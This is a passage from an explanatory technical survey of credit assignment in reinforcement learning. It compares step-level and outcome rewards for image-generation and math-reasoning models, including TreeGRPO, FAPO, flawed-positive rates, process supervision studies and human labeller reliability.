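TreeGRPO has the highest score on the reward model used in training and takes less than half as long per update as DanceGRPO. Results are mixed on the other three scorers, which were not used in this training. DanceGRPO scores higher than TreeGRPO on ImageReward and on CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, but the untrained model has the best CLIP score. The comparison includes no human ratings.

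It also doesn't separate the effect of better credit from the effect of using less compute per picture. Ding and Ye did not train a version that generated the same tree but gave each picture's score to every step on its path. The number of pictures matters, since a tree with 8 finished pictures reached only 0.327 on HPS-v2.1, below DanceGRPO, and one with 64 reached 0.382.

### Favouring early steps in advance

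A trainer can also decide in advance that early steps deserve more credit. Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, do this for training on preference pairs. They assume that each step has its own hidden reward and that a picture's quality is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ belongs to the first denoising step and γ is at most 1. Setting γ to 1 gives every step equal weight. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, for example, the first ten steps get about 65 per cent of the total weight and the last step gets less than 1 per cent of the first step's weight. During training, the program samples steps in proportion to these weights and applies a DPO loss to them.

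Their reason is that people check the shapes and the match to the prompt first, and look at details only if those are right. This is plausible when a picture has the wrong animals in it, but less convincing when two pictures have the same good layout and the choice may depend entirely on a deformed hand. A fixed γ gives the late steps the same small weight in both cases.

Yang, Chen and Zhou describe their results as competitive with strong baselines. Unlike branching, their method assigns credit without generating extra images, but it bases the weights on an assumption about how people judge images, not on a measurement.

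### Training without the sampled steps

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that the field had grown to more than 200 papers by 2026. Many of them refine the credit for each step. DenseGRPO, for example, predicts the finished picture after every step and uses the change in its score as that step's reward. The survey reports a PickScore of 23.1 for DenseGRPO and 22.5 for Flow-GRPO. But Flow-GRPO's own paper reports 23.3, so the gain may depend on the training setup.

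The largest reported speedups come from methods that discard the sampled steps altogether. DiffusionNFT generates finished pictures and divides them into high-scoring and low-scoring ones. It then adds noise to them and trains the network with a version of its original objective, towards the good pictures and away from the bad ones. It never needs the probability of a denoising step. Liu, He and Li report that it is 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 on GenEval within 1,000 updates. (Flow-GRPO's paper gives the same model 0.63 before training, so the two papers must have generated their pictures differently.)

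Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) is simpler still. It multiplies the original training loss by the picture's advantage, and the survey reports that it is 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. The AWM paper proves that DDPO's policy gradient is equivalent to this kind of training with noisier targets, which suggests that much of the speedup comes from removing noise. Another study in the survey varied the training objective, the sampler and the method of estimating a picture's probability. The estimation method mattered most, and estimates based on the finished picture did much better than those based on the probabilities of the sampled steps.

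AWM and DiffusionNFT don't need to find out which steps earned the score. AWM applies the same advantage at every noise level, and DiffusionNFT treats a good picture as good at every noise level, so both still use a form of uniform credit. They do remove the random path the picture happened to take.

They also resemble reward-weighted regression, which performed worse than DDPO in 2023. But reward-weighted regression never gave a picture a negative weight, so it could imitate good pictures but not move away from bad ones. It also collected 10,000 pictures per round, compared with DDPO's 256, but Black and colleagues found that more frequent rounds did not close the performance gap.

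### Slower training or a worse model?

TreeGRPO's choice of windows also indicates how unequal the steps are. In its best setting for HPS-v2.1, half of the windows began at the first step, and only about 6 per cent reached steps 6 to 8, where He and colleagues had found almost no effect on the score. The HPS-v2.1 score was 0.374 in that setting, 0.358 when about 17 per cent of windows reached those steps, and 0.363 when fewer than 1 per cent did, although the aesthetic score rose in the last case. With one random seed per setting, these differences are too small to identify the best balance, but a model can improve a great deal with little training on its late steps.

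The evidence that crediting every step equally slows training is fairly strong. On GenEval, He and colleagues reached a score of 0.95 after about 2,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed about 5,600. In their comparisons, the method that treats steps differently also took less training time, even including the time spent on branching.

It is much less clear whether uniform credit also leads to a worse final model. After 3,800 updates, He and colleagues' method scored 0.97 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.88, but Flow-GRPO was still improving and later reached 0.95. On PickScore, their method was still ahead after 1,200 updates, and they concluded that it has a higher ceiling. That is possible, but a person may not be able to see a difference of 1 or 2 per cent in the score used for training. DiffusionNFT, which applies one verdict at every noise level, reached 0.98 on GenEval, which is also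 evidence against uniform credit having a low ceiling.

GenEval cannot answer this question because it mostly tests what the early steps decide. A method that neglected the late steps could score 0.98 and still draw bad hands. Answering it would require people to rate the fine detail in images from models trained with and without separate credit for each step, with both kinds trained until they stopped improving.

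## Does a right answer show that the reasoning was right?

A right answer does not show that the reasoning was right, and on hard problems, solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical reasoning, contains model-written solutions to competition problems. Among the solutions with right answers, annotators found at least one wrong step in 32.2 per cent of those from the OlympiadBench problem set and 51.8 per cent of those from Omni-MATH. Uniform credit rewards these steps along with the sound ones. The harm this does depends on what the wrong step contributed to the answer.

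### Corrected, harmless or relied on

The model corrects some of its wrong steps. In the multiplication example, it wrote that 18 × 5 is 80, checked it, and used 90 instead.

Other errors are harmless because the answer doesn't depend on them. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.3-70B had to find a number k. It derived an equation containing 24k instead of 12k. It tried k = 5, got 60 instead of 0, and concluded that 5 was not a solution. It then gave 5 as its final answer, which is right but didn't come from the equation.

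The third possibility is that the answer relies on the mistake and is right by luck. In another of their examples, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set whose largest member is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the problem asks for the sum of A. Each number a in A accounts for 2^(a−1) of Bob's sets, but the model used 2^(a−1) − 1. It then tried sets of consecutive integers starting at 1, never matched the total, and settled on the numbers 1 to 10, which add up to 55. The correct set is 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, which also adds up to 55.

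Two mistakes can also cancel each other out. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a model that had to count the horses in a photograph. It missed one horse, counted a nonexistent one behind a fence, and correctly answered four.

An outcome verdict gives all these solutions the same score, even though a habit of correcting mistakes will help on new problems and a guess that happens to add up to 55 won't. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verdicts, points out that whether such a reward is a mistake depends on its purpose. The verdict is correct if the designer wants right answers, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

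### Written steps that the answer does not use

Reading a solution doesn't always show whether the answer depended on a step. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests for dependence by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and making the model answer immediately. If the answer is as probable after a few words as after the full text, the rest of the reasoning made little difference to it.

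In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks using outcome verdicts alone. The written reasoning's influence on the answer fell in 19 of the tasks, and in 18 it ended close to zero. The researchers also deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, with and without the original question. If the reasoning is complete enough, the two answers should agree. Agreement fell in 17 tasks.

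On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about 5 percentage points better on average than one trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, the model trained with reasoning did 18 points better. So for some tasks uniform credit reinforced text that contributed nothing to the result, and errors in that text could not lower the score.

This can change with a little training on good examples. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures were near zero and first trained the model to imitate a stronger model's worked explanations. With 64 explanations, the later outcome training produced reasoning that influenced the answer much more. With larger sets, accuracy also rose, from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent. Without any examples, adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, but accuracy stayed about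 the same.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, instead planted errors in school arithmetic solutions that OLMo-2-1B, another small model, had got right. They altered an early step and had the model write the rest again. Some continuations still reached the right answer and others carried the error through. They then trained simple classifiers to recognise the planted errors from the model's internal activity. For one type of error, a classifier rated a corrupted solution as more likely to contain the error than a clean one about 80 to 84 per cent of the time at all 13 stages of outcome training, with no clear trend. Over the same stages, the model's accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent without any sign that it represented errors more clearly. However, the first stage they examined came after 200 training steps, so they would have missed an earlier change.

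### The case for crediting repaired mistakes

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, argues that penalising a mistake can be harmful if the model later repairs it. Suppose the model is partway through a solution and can take either a step that leads directly to the answer or one that contains an error. The value is higher after the first step, so a method that credits each step with its advantage will penalise the error. But the model needs to make errors to practise finding and repairing them. If the trainer rewards only the final answer, the mistake, its discovery and its repair all get credit whenever the answer is right. The Kimi team therefore trained without a network to estimate values, which also saved computation.

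But uniform credit gives the same average update as true advantages, so it penalises an error just as much. Suppose the model picks a sound step and an error equally often, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time after the sound step and 40 per cent after the error. The average score is 0.6, so the error has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Under uniform credit, the error gets +0.4 in the 40 per cent of cases where the model recovers and −0.6 in the 60 per cent where it doesn't, which averages 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.2. The same calculation applies to Kimi's training rule at the start of each round, when it is an ordinary policy gradient with the average score as its baseline. Accurate values would credit the repair more precisely, because the chance of success jumps when the model corrects the error.

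The argument is stronger against methods that penalise invalid steps whether or not the model repairs them. If the model always recovers from an error, the error has no effect on success, so an outcome verdict doesn't discourage it, but a step-level penalty does. For example, when Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error, it learned to write only the steps it was very confident about, and its progress then stalled.

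*Kimi k1.5* presents the argument as a hypothesis and doesn't report a comparison with a value network. Its results show that a model can become very strong without one. The model scored 77.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and 96.2 per cent on an easier set of 500 problems. The team also added a length reward that favours short right answers over long ones, which discourages detours. They introduced it only after an initial period of training because it could slow early progress.

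They also removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, because a model can get these right through wrong reasoning. They asked a model to guess the answer to each remaining question without reasoning, and discarded the question if the model succeeded within eight attempts. Random guessing would succeed within eight attempts about 90 per cent of the time with four possible answers, but less than 1 per cent of the time with a thousand.

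### How common are flawed positives during training?

A rollout that reaches the right answer is a flawed positive if it contains even one invalid step. The term therefore covers mistakes the model later corrects, harmless mistakes, and mistakes it relies on. Ding and colleagues also apply the term when a step is unjustified but happens to be true. In one of their examples, the model correctly assumes that a root shared by several equations is 1, but gives no reason.

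In one study, the language model Qwen3-32B checked the reasoning in right-answer rollouts from three models: a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, a 70-billion-parameter general model and a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Between 20 and 40 per cent were flawed positives, meaning right answers reached through flawed reasoning.

Flawed positives were most common on the questions the model rarely solved. As the 7-billion-parameter model trained on outcome verdicts, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30 per cent.

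These figures depend on the judge, and many judges report too many flaws. Ding and colleagues tested several on right-answer solutions from *ProcessBench*, where annotations showed which ones were really flawed:

| Judge | Flagged solutions that were really flawed | Flawed solutions that the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% |
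| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 87.5% | 91.4% |

The smallest judge catches nearly every flaw, but almost a third of the flaws it reports aren't real. Such judges often flag trivial matters, such as an unsimplified fraction. Qwen3-32B, which produced the 30 per cent figure, is more reliable. If its error rates were the same on the training rollouts, the true share would be 30 × 0.851 / 0.908, or about 28 per cent, so over-reporting doesn't account for the result. If a weaker judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had flagged 30 per cent, the true share would be about 21 per cent.

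Lu and colleagues instead found judges that missed flaws. While training an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and pictures, they collected about 20,600 flawed positives, which are rollouts that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. These made up 8.9 per cent of all the model's rollouts and roughly 15 per cent of those with right answers. When the researchers checked 1,000 by hand, 95.8 per cent contained errors. A 32-billion-parameter judge that saw only the correct final answer caught half of the flawed positives, while the same judge with a full reference solution caught 82 per cent. The comparison favours the judge with the full solution, because the researchers built the test set from rollouts that such a judge had rejected. Still, a judge that knows only the answer has little to check the steps against.

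### What happens when training penalises them?

Ding and colleagues first tried treating flawed positives as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first than with ordinary outcome training, but ended up clearly better on the 2024 AIME. They concluded that rewarding flawed positives helps early on, when the model can rarely produce a sound solution, but later holds the model back by reinforcing unreliable reasoning.

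Their method, FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization), is designed to encourage flawed positives early in training, when they help, and discourage them later. A right answer with sound reasoning scores 1, a flawed positive 0, and a wrong answer −1. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score. Suppose an early group of eight rollouts has one sound solution, two flawed positives and five wrong answers. The average is (1 − 5) / 8 = −0.5, so the flawed positives are 0.5 above average and training encourages them. A later group might have five sound solutions, two flawed positives and one wrong answer. The average is then +0.5, so the flawed positives are 0.5 below it and training discourages them. The switch happens when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, so the trainer doesn't need to set a schedule.

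Running Qwen3-32B on every rollout would be too slow, so FAPO uses the 4-billion-parameter judge in the last row of the table, which was trained to find the first error in a solution. The judge added less than 20 per cent to the training time. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, FAPO raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME, from 29.5 to 33.5 per cent on the 2025 AIME, and from 28.6 to 33.6 per cent on a programming test. These tests score the final answer or program, so the gains are not just higher scores from the judge.

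It is less clear how much training should encourage flawed positives early on. In a comparison with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ordinary training reached 32.1. The other three settings, which by the paper's formula correspond to scoring a flawed positive at 1/3, 0 and −1/3, reached 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6 respectively. The harshest setting, which did best, stops encouraging flawed positives once there is one sound solution for every two wrong answers.

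The evidence for better reasoning is weaker than the evidence for better answers. Qwen3-32B flagged fewer flaws after FAPO, but it had also labelled the training data for the smaller judge, so the policy may partly have learned to avoid what Qwen3-32B flags. The researchers therefore checked 20 right answers by hand from each model on each of three tests. They found flawed positives in 15 of the ordinary model's 60 answers and 9 of the FAPO model's 60. This also suggests better reasoning, but the samples are small. Most of the flawed positives, 10 of the 15 and 7 of the 9, came from a multiple-choice science test, which fits the Kimi team's decision to exclude such questions.

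FAPO also penalises some of the behaviour that *Kimi k1.5* treats as worth protecting. Its judge looks for the earliest error, and Ding and colleagues say that a solution can count as flawed if it depends heavily on long self-correction. Because GRPO gives every token the same advantage, the penalty applies to the repair as well as to the mistake. FAPO's solutions became shorter in later training, which the researchers regard as more efficient. This didn't reduce accuracy on the problems they tested, but it could be a disadvantage on harder problems where the model has to try several approaches. Training with a penalty that spares corrected mistakes would test this directly.

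### The argument that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary outcome training. As noted earlier, they conclude that it makes sound reasoning more common, provided that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Write α for the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is sound and β for the chance when it isn't. If a share p of the rollouts reason soundly, the average score is pα + (1 − p)β, and with large groups the average GRPO advantages are

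sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose 20 per cent of rollouts reason soundly, α is 70 per cent and β is 7.5 per cent. The average score is 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.2. Before division by σ, sound reasoning has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5, and unsound reasoning has 0.075 − 0.2 = −0.125. But the −0.125 is an average over many failures and a few lucky successes, and each lucky success gets 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, the same as a success from sound reasoning.

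This is why the theorem doesn't contradict the constant 30 per cent that Ding and colleagues found. The theorem compares sound reasoning with all unsound reasoning, whereas they compare sound with flawed reasoning among right answers only. The table continues the example to a point where 60 per cent of rollouts reason soundly. In one version β stays at 7.5 per cent, and in the other it rises to 45 per cent.

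| Share of all rollouts | Start | Later, β still 7.5% | Later, β now 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 14% | 42% | 42% |
| Unsound reasoning, right answer | 6% | 3% | 18% |
| **Flawed share of right answers** | **30%** | **7%** | **30%** |

In both versions, α remains greater than β and sound reasoning triples, as the theorem predicts. The two papers differ on how β changes. Wen and colleagues expect it to fall during training as false associations weaken, which would widen the gap between α and β. If α and the flawed share both stay constant, β must rise, because training replaces unsound reasoning that fails with unsound reasoning that happens to succeed.

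β might rise because the reward treats all right answers to a question alike. A policy that maximises the score while staying close to its starting point multiplies the probability of every right-answer rollout by the same factor, so the proportion of them with flawed reasoning doesn't change. Sound reasoning becomes a larger share only if it has some further advantage, such as working on other questions too. For example, counting sets by their largest member helps with many problems, while guessing the numbers 1 to 10 helps with one. The result therefore depends on the training questions and on how well the model generalises. As the task-advantage ratio implies, a false method that works often enough on those questions will also become more common.

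The measurements also differ. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose slowly in the training run by Wen and colleagues but stayed flat in the run by Ding and colleagues. Both runs used a similar training method and the same collection of mathematics problems, but the models and judges were different. Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter general model and had an 8-billion-parameter judge check each solution several times, while Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. Either the model or the judge could explain the different results, and running both judges on the same rollouts would help to separate the two effects.

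### Counting only successes with sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues developed their theory to settle a dispute about whether outcome training teaches models anything new. A common measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Trained models do better with one attempt, but their untrained versions often catch up when K is large. Some researchers concluded that the untrained model could already produce all the correct solutions and that training only made them more likely.

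But more attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. A model that gives the right answer 2 per cent of the time, whether or not its reasoning is sound, has a 73 per cent chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts. If only a tenth of its right answers come from sound reasoning, its chance of at least one sound solution is 12 per cent. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought) are correct.

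The researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome verdicts. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up in Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead in CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The benefit was less clear on two easier mathematics sets, and there was none on a set with many physics problems. With so many attempts, a judge that occasionally accepted bad reasoning could distort the result, so the researchers also calculated a version of the score that required every check of a solution to agree, and the trained model still scored highly.

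Outcome training can therefore make sound solutions more common without making a right answer reliable evidence of sound reasoning. A user who sees only one right answer cares about the share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning, not the total number of sound solutions.

### Rewarding steps as well as answers

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared mixtures of outcome and step rewards. They trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school math problems. The step reward was the proportion of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far more steps than the reference. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions and the validity of the reasoning on 45.

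| Training reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 0.56 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 0.22 |

Outcome training made the model's answers more accurate but its reasoning less valid, while a reward based mostly on steps improved both. Step rewards alone gave the highest accuracy but the least valid reasoning. Those solutions contained many correct calculations but were long and often contradicted themselves, so matching a reference calculation evidently doesn't ensure that the reasoning is valid.

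The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions. The difference between 0.40 and 0.60 is 9 questions out of 45, and each mixture had only one training run. The untrained model also answered directly, without written reasoning, so part of every gain may come from writing out the steps. A correct step could also lose credit if it follows a valid route that isn't in the reference solution.

Checking the reasoning also improved accuracy in larger models. *PRIME* (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model to check solutions and compared a reward for the answer alone with one that also required consistent reasoning. The second reward raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 41.7 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2 to 47.1 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter one. On the 2024 AIME, both models gained more than 8 percentage points. The paper attributes the difference to lucky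 guesses that the answer-only reward had reinforced, though accuracy alone can't confirm that explanation.

Lu and colleagues tested the harm from flawed positives more directly, although they used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They trained copies of their model on 50,000 solutions with right answers, of which 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent were flawed. On one visual mathematics test, the model scored 59.1 before this training, 63.1 after training on only sound solutions, and 61.3 when 30 per cent were flawed. On another, the scores were 76.8, 78.6 and 77.0. The flawed solutions removed nearly half of the improvement on the first test and most of it on the second. On a test of perceiving detail in high-resolution pictures, they made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because such tests also check only the final answer, so a model can pass them with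 flawed reasoning.

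## What do human verdicts on single steps add?

Human verdicts on single steps show where a solution went wrong. If a 20-line solution ends in a wrong answer, an outcome verdict counts against all 20 lines, while a person who reads it may find that the first 11 lines are correct and the mistake is in line 12. Two studies, from 2022 and 2023, measured the benefit of this information in mathematics and reached different conclusions about whether it leads to more right answers.

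### Similar answers, different reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in two ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The outcome-based version wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, imitated those with the right answer, and repeated the process. The other version imitated worked solutions that people had written. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per question and gave the most common answer.

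The outcome-trained version got 23.5 per cent of the answers wrong, and the version that imitated people got 22.3 per cent wrong. They differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with right answers, annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8 per cent of those from the outcome-trained version and 11.4 per cent of those from the version that imitated people. One such solution was for a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The solution included the step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", then gave the right total for two days.

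Worked solutions are examples for the model to copy, not verdicts on its own steps. To collect verdicts, Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in solutions by the version that imitated people. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. They trained a step reward model on the resulting 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. They also trained an outcome reward model on copied labels, under which every step counts as correct if the final answer is right. They then used each reward model to help choose among 96 solutions from the same version.

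| Training | How the system chose | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model with copied labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model with human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Human verdicts on single steps improved both figures by less than one percentage point over labels copied from the outcome. Annotators checked 200 right answers per system, so the difference between 4.4 and 3.5 per cent is about two solutions. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from the worked solutions and from having a reward model at all.

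The copied labels worked well because the reward model didn't learn them literally. It agreed with the human labels on 85 per cent of steps, but with the copied labels it was trained on for only 77 per cent. This is partly expected, as with the image scorers trained on copied labels. If a solution goes wrong at line 6, nothing in line 2 reveals it, so the model does best by rating line 2 as probably fine. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step may also be easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom help to reach a right answer.

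### 800,000 step labels

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI collected far more labels. Labellers read solutions written by a version of GPT-4 to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. They marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and in nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step. After removing quality checks and unfinished work, the researchers had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

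Solutions with obvious errors would have taught the reward model little, so the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the latest step reward model. Each of these had to contain a mistake the model had missed. The researchers retrained the model on the new labels and repeated this over ten rounds. In a later simulation, they estimated that a label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

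In the test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. Each reward model picked one solution per problem, which was graded only on its final answer. The step reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, for example, but lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.25. The step reward model picked a right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, even though it had trained on about ten times as many solutions as the step reward model. On 234 questions from recent school exams and competitions, with 100 solutions each, the step reward model scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome reward model 63.8 and the most common answer 61.3.

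The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so their labels might not explain the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Human labels for every variation would have cost too much, so they used the large step reward model in place of people. One set of labels marked the first mistake the large model found, another recorded only whether it found any mistake, and a third came from checking the final answer.

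The models trained on step labels chose solutions best at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large reward model also worked better than answer checks, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The comparison between the large model's two sets of labels is the most informative, because both came from the same judge and the gap in results therefore measures the value of knowing where the first mistake is. But this judge was more consistent than a group of people would be. The study shows that step labels produce a better judge, but it didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, so it doesn't show whether they also produce a better policy.

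### Why the studies disagreed about answers

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the amount of data. In their experiments, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only as their number grew. Uesato and colleagues had step labels on 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as Lightman and colleagues, but trained their outcome reward model on 96 solutions per problem.

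The difficulty of the problems probably matters too, because step labels add more information on hard ones. Lightman and colleagues point out that when most solutions fail, a reward model learns very little from one more failure. Information can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If half of all solutions succeed, an outcome verdict carries 1 bit. If a mistake is equally likely at any of ten steps, its location adds 3.3 bits for each failure, or 1.7 bits per solution on average. If only 5 per cent succeed, the verdict carries 0.3 bits and the location adds an average of 3.2 bits per solution.

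Later results have weakened the case for paying people for these labels. Kimi k1.5 scored 96.2 per cent on the same 500 MATH problems without rewarding individual steps in its reinforcement learning, although it started from a different model. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a move from human step labels to automatic ones, many of which come from sampling continuations.

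Outcome labels can even train a model to find wrong steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write an analysis of a solution before judging it, and rewarded only the verdict on the outcome. The model scored 85.2 on the error-finding benchmark *ProcessBench*, above a 72-billion-parameter step reward model and several leading commercial models but below OpenAI's o1-mini. Earlier models trained on outcome labels had done poorly on this test, and the paper credits the written analysis for the improvement.

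Step labels also carry a risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that badly specified step rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards. In the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, for example, rewarding only steps that matched a reference produced long solutions that contradicted themselves.

### How reliable are people as judges of steps?

People agree well on the first wrong step when they know that the answer is wrong. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators and accepted 21, each of whom had found the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions. They later dropped four who often disagreed with the others, which removed about a fifth of the data. Among the rest, two annotators agreed 92 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This agreement is slightly inflated because the researchers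 had used the same solutions to decide whom to drop.

On solutions with right answers, annotators agreed 87 per cent of the time about whether all the steps were correct, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Most of these solutions are sound, so two people who each flagged 11 per cent of them at random would agree 80 per cent of the time. The figure of 19.8 per cent for the outcome-trained version is an average over annotators. At least one annotator found a wrong step in 31.7 per cent of its solutions with right answers, but both did in only 7.9 per cent, a quarter of the solutions that either annotator flagged.

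Some of these disagreements were trivial. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen flawed positives and thought one was correct. An annotator had rejected it because of a blank line before the answer. But human verdicts on steps are least reliable for solutions with right answers, where an outcome verdict can't help find the mistakes.

The labels also can't credit a model for correcting itself, which current reasoning models often do. In the multiplication example, the annotators would mark line 3 as the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues would then count line 4, which repairs the mistake, as incorrect too, while Lightman and colleagues' labellers would stop at line 3.

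The time needed to label steps depends on the problem. Labelling 800,000 steps would take about 13,000 hours at one minute per step, but 200,000 hours at the 15 minutes per step that mathematicians needed for olympiad-level proofs. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls step labels the "gold standard" for credit assignment but considers them expensive, and analyses a compromise in which people label only every k-th step. For some tasks, labelling requires expertise as well as time. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a computer chip, where anyone can measure the power use of a finished layout but only an expert could judge each design decision.

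### Knowing how it ended

Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a complete reference solution, while Lightman and colleagues gave theirs only the final answer, to avoid biasing them towards one method. They thought the answer would help annotators notice their own misunderstandings. In the main phase of Lightman and colleagues' data collection, about 87 per cent of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, so an annotator could usually expect to find a mistake.

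People judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

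Across seven such pairs, the average difference was 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9 per cent, and the two equally in the rest. The instructions told them to judge the thinking behind the decision. In the paper's other experiments, students who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still depended on outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

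Baron and Hershey accept the outcome as evidence about the quality of a decision when the decision-maker may have known something that the judge doesn't. Similarly, a wrong answer proves that a solution contains a mistake, which is a good reason to read it more carefully. But if labellers read wrong solutions more carefully than right ones, the same false line may get a bad label in a failed solution and a good label in a successful one. The human step label then partly reflects the outcome, even though a person has read the step.

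This bias can affect verdicts more when a step is a judgment instead of a calculation. Whether 18 × 5 is 80 doesn't depend on the final answer, but Lightman and colleagues' labellers also had to reject steps that were merely unreasonable. An agent's decision to search a plausible file can look foolish once the labeller knows that the bug was elsewhere. Neither study measured the effect. To test it directly, researchers could give two groups of labellers the same opening steps with different endings, and give a third group the opening steps alone.

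### When a reaction comes a moment late

A person can also judge steps as they happen. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches an agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these reactions and takes the action it expects the trainer to like most.

People react late, which makes it hard to tell which action they are judging. In one of the test games, a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out, and the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each key press was a response to a single action and that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Each action's share of the credit is the probability that it was the target. If the trainer presses a key just as an action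 ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

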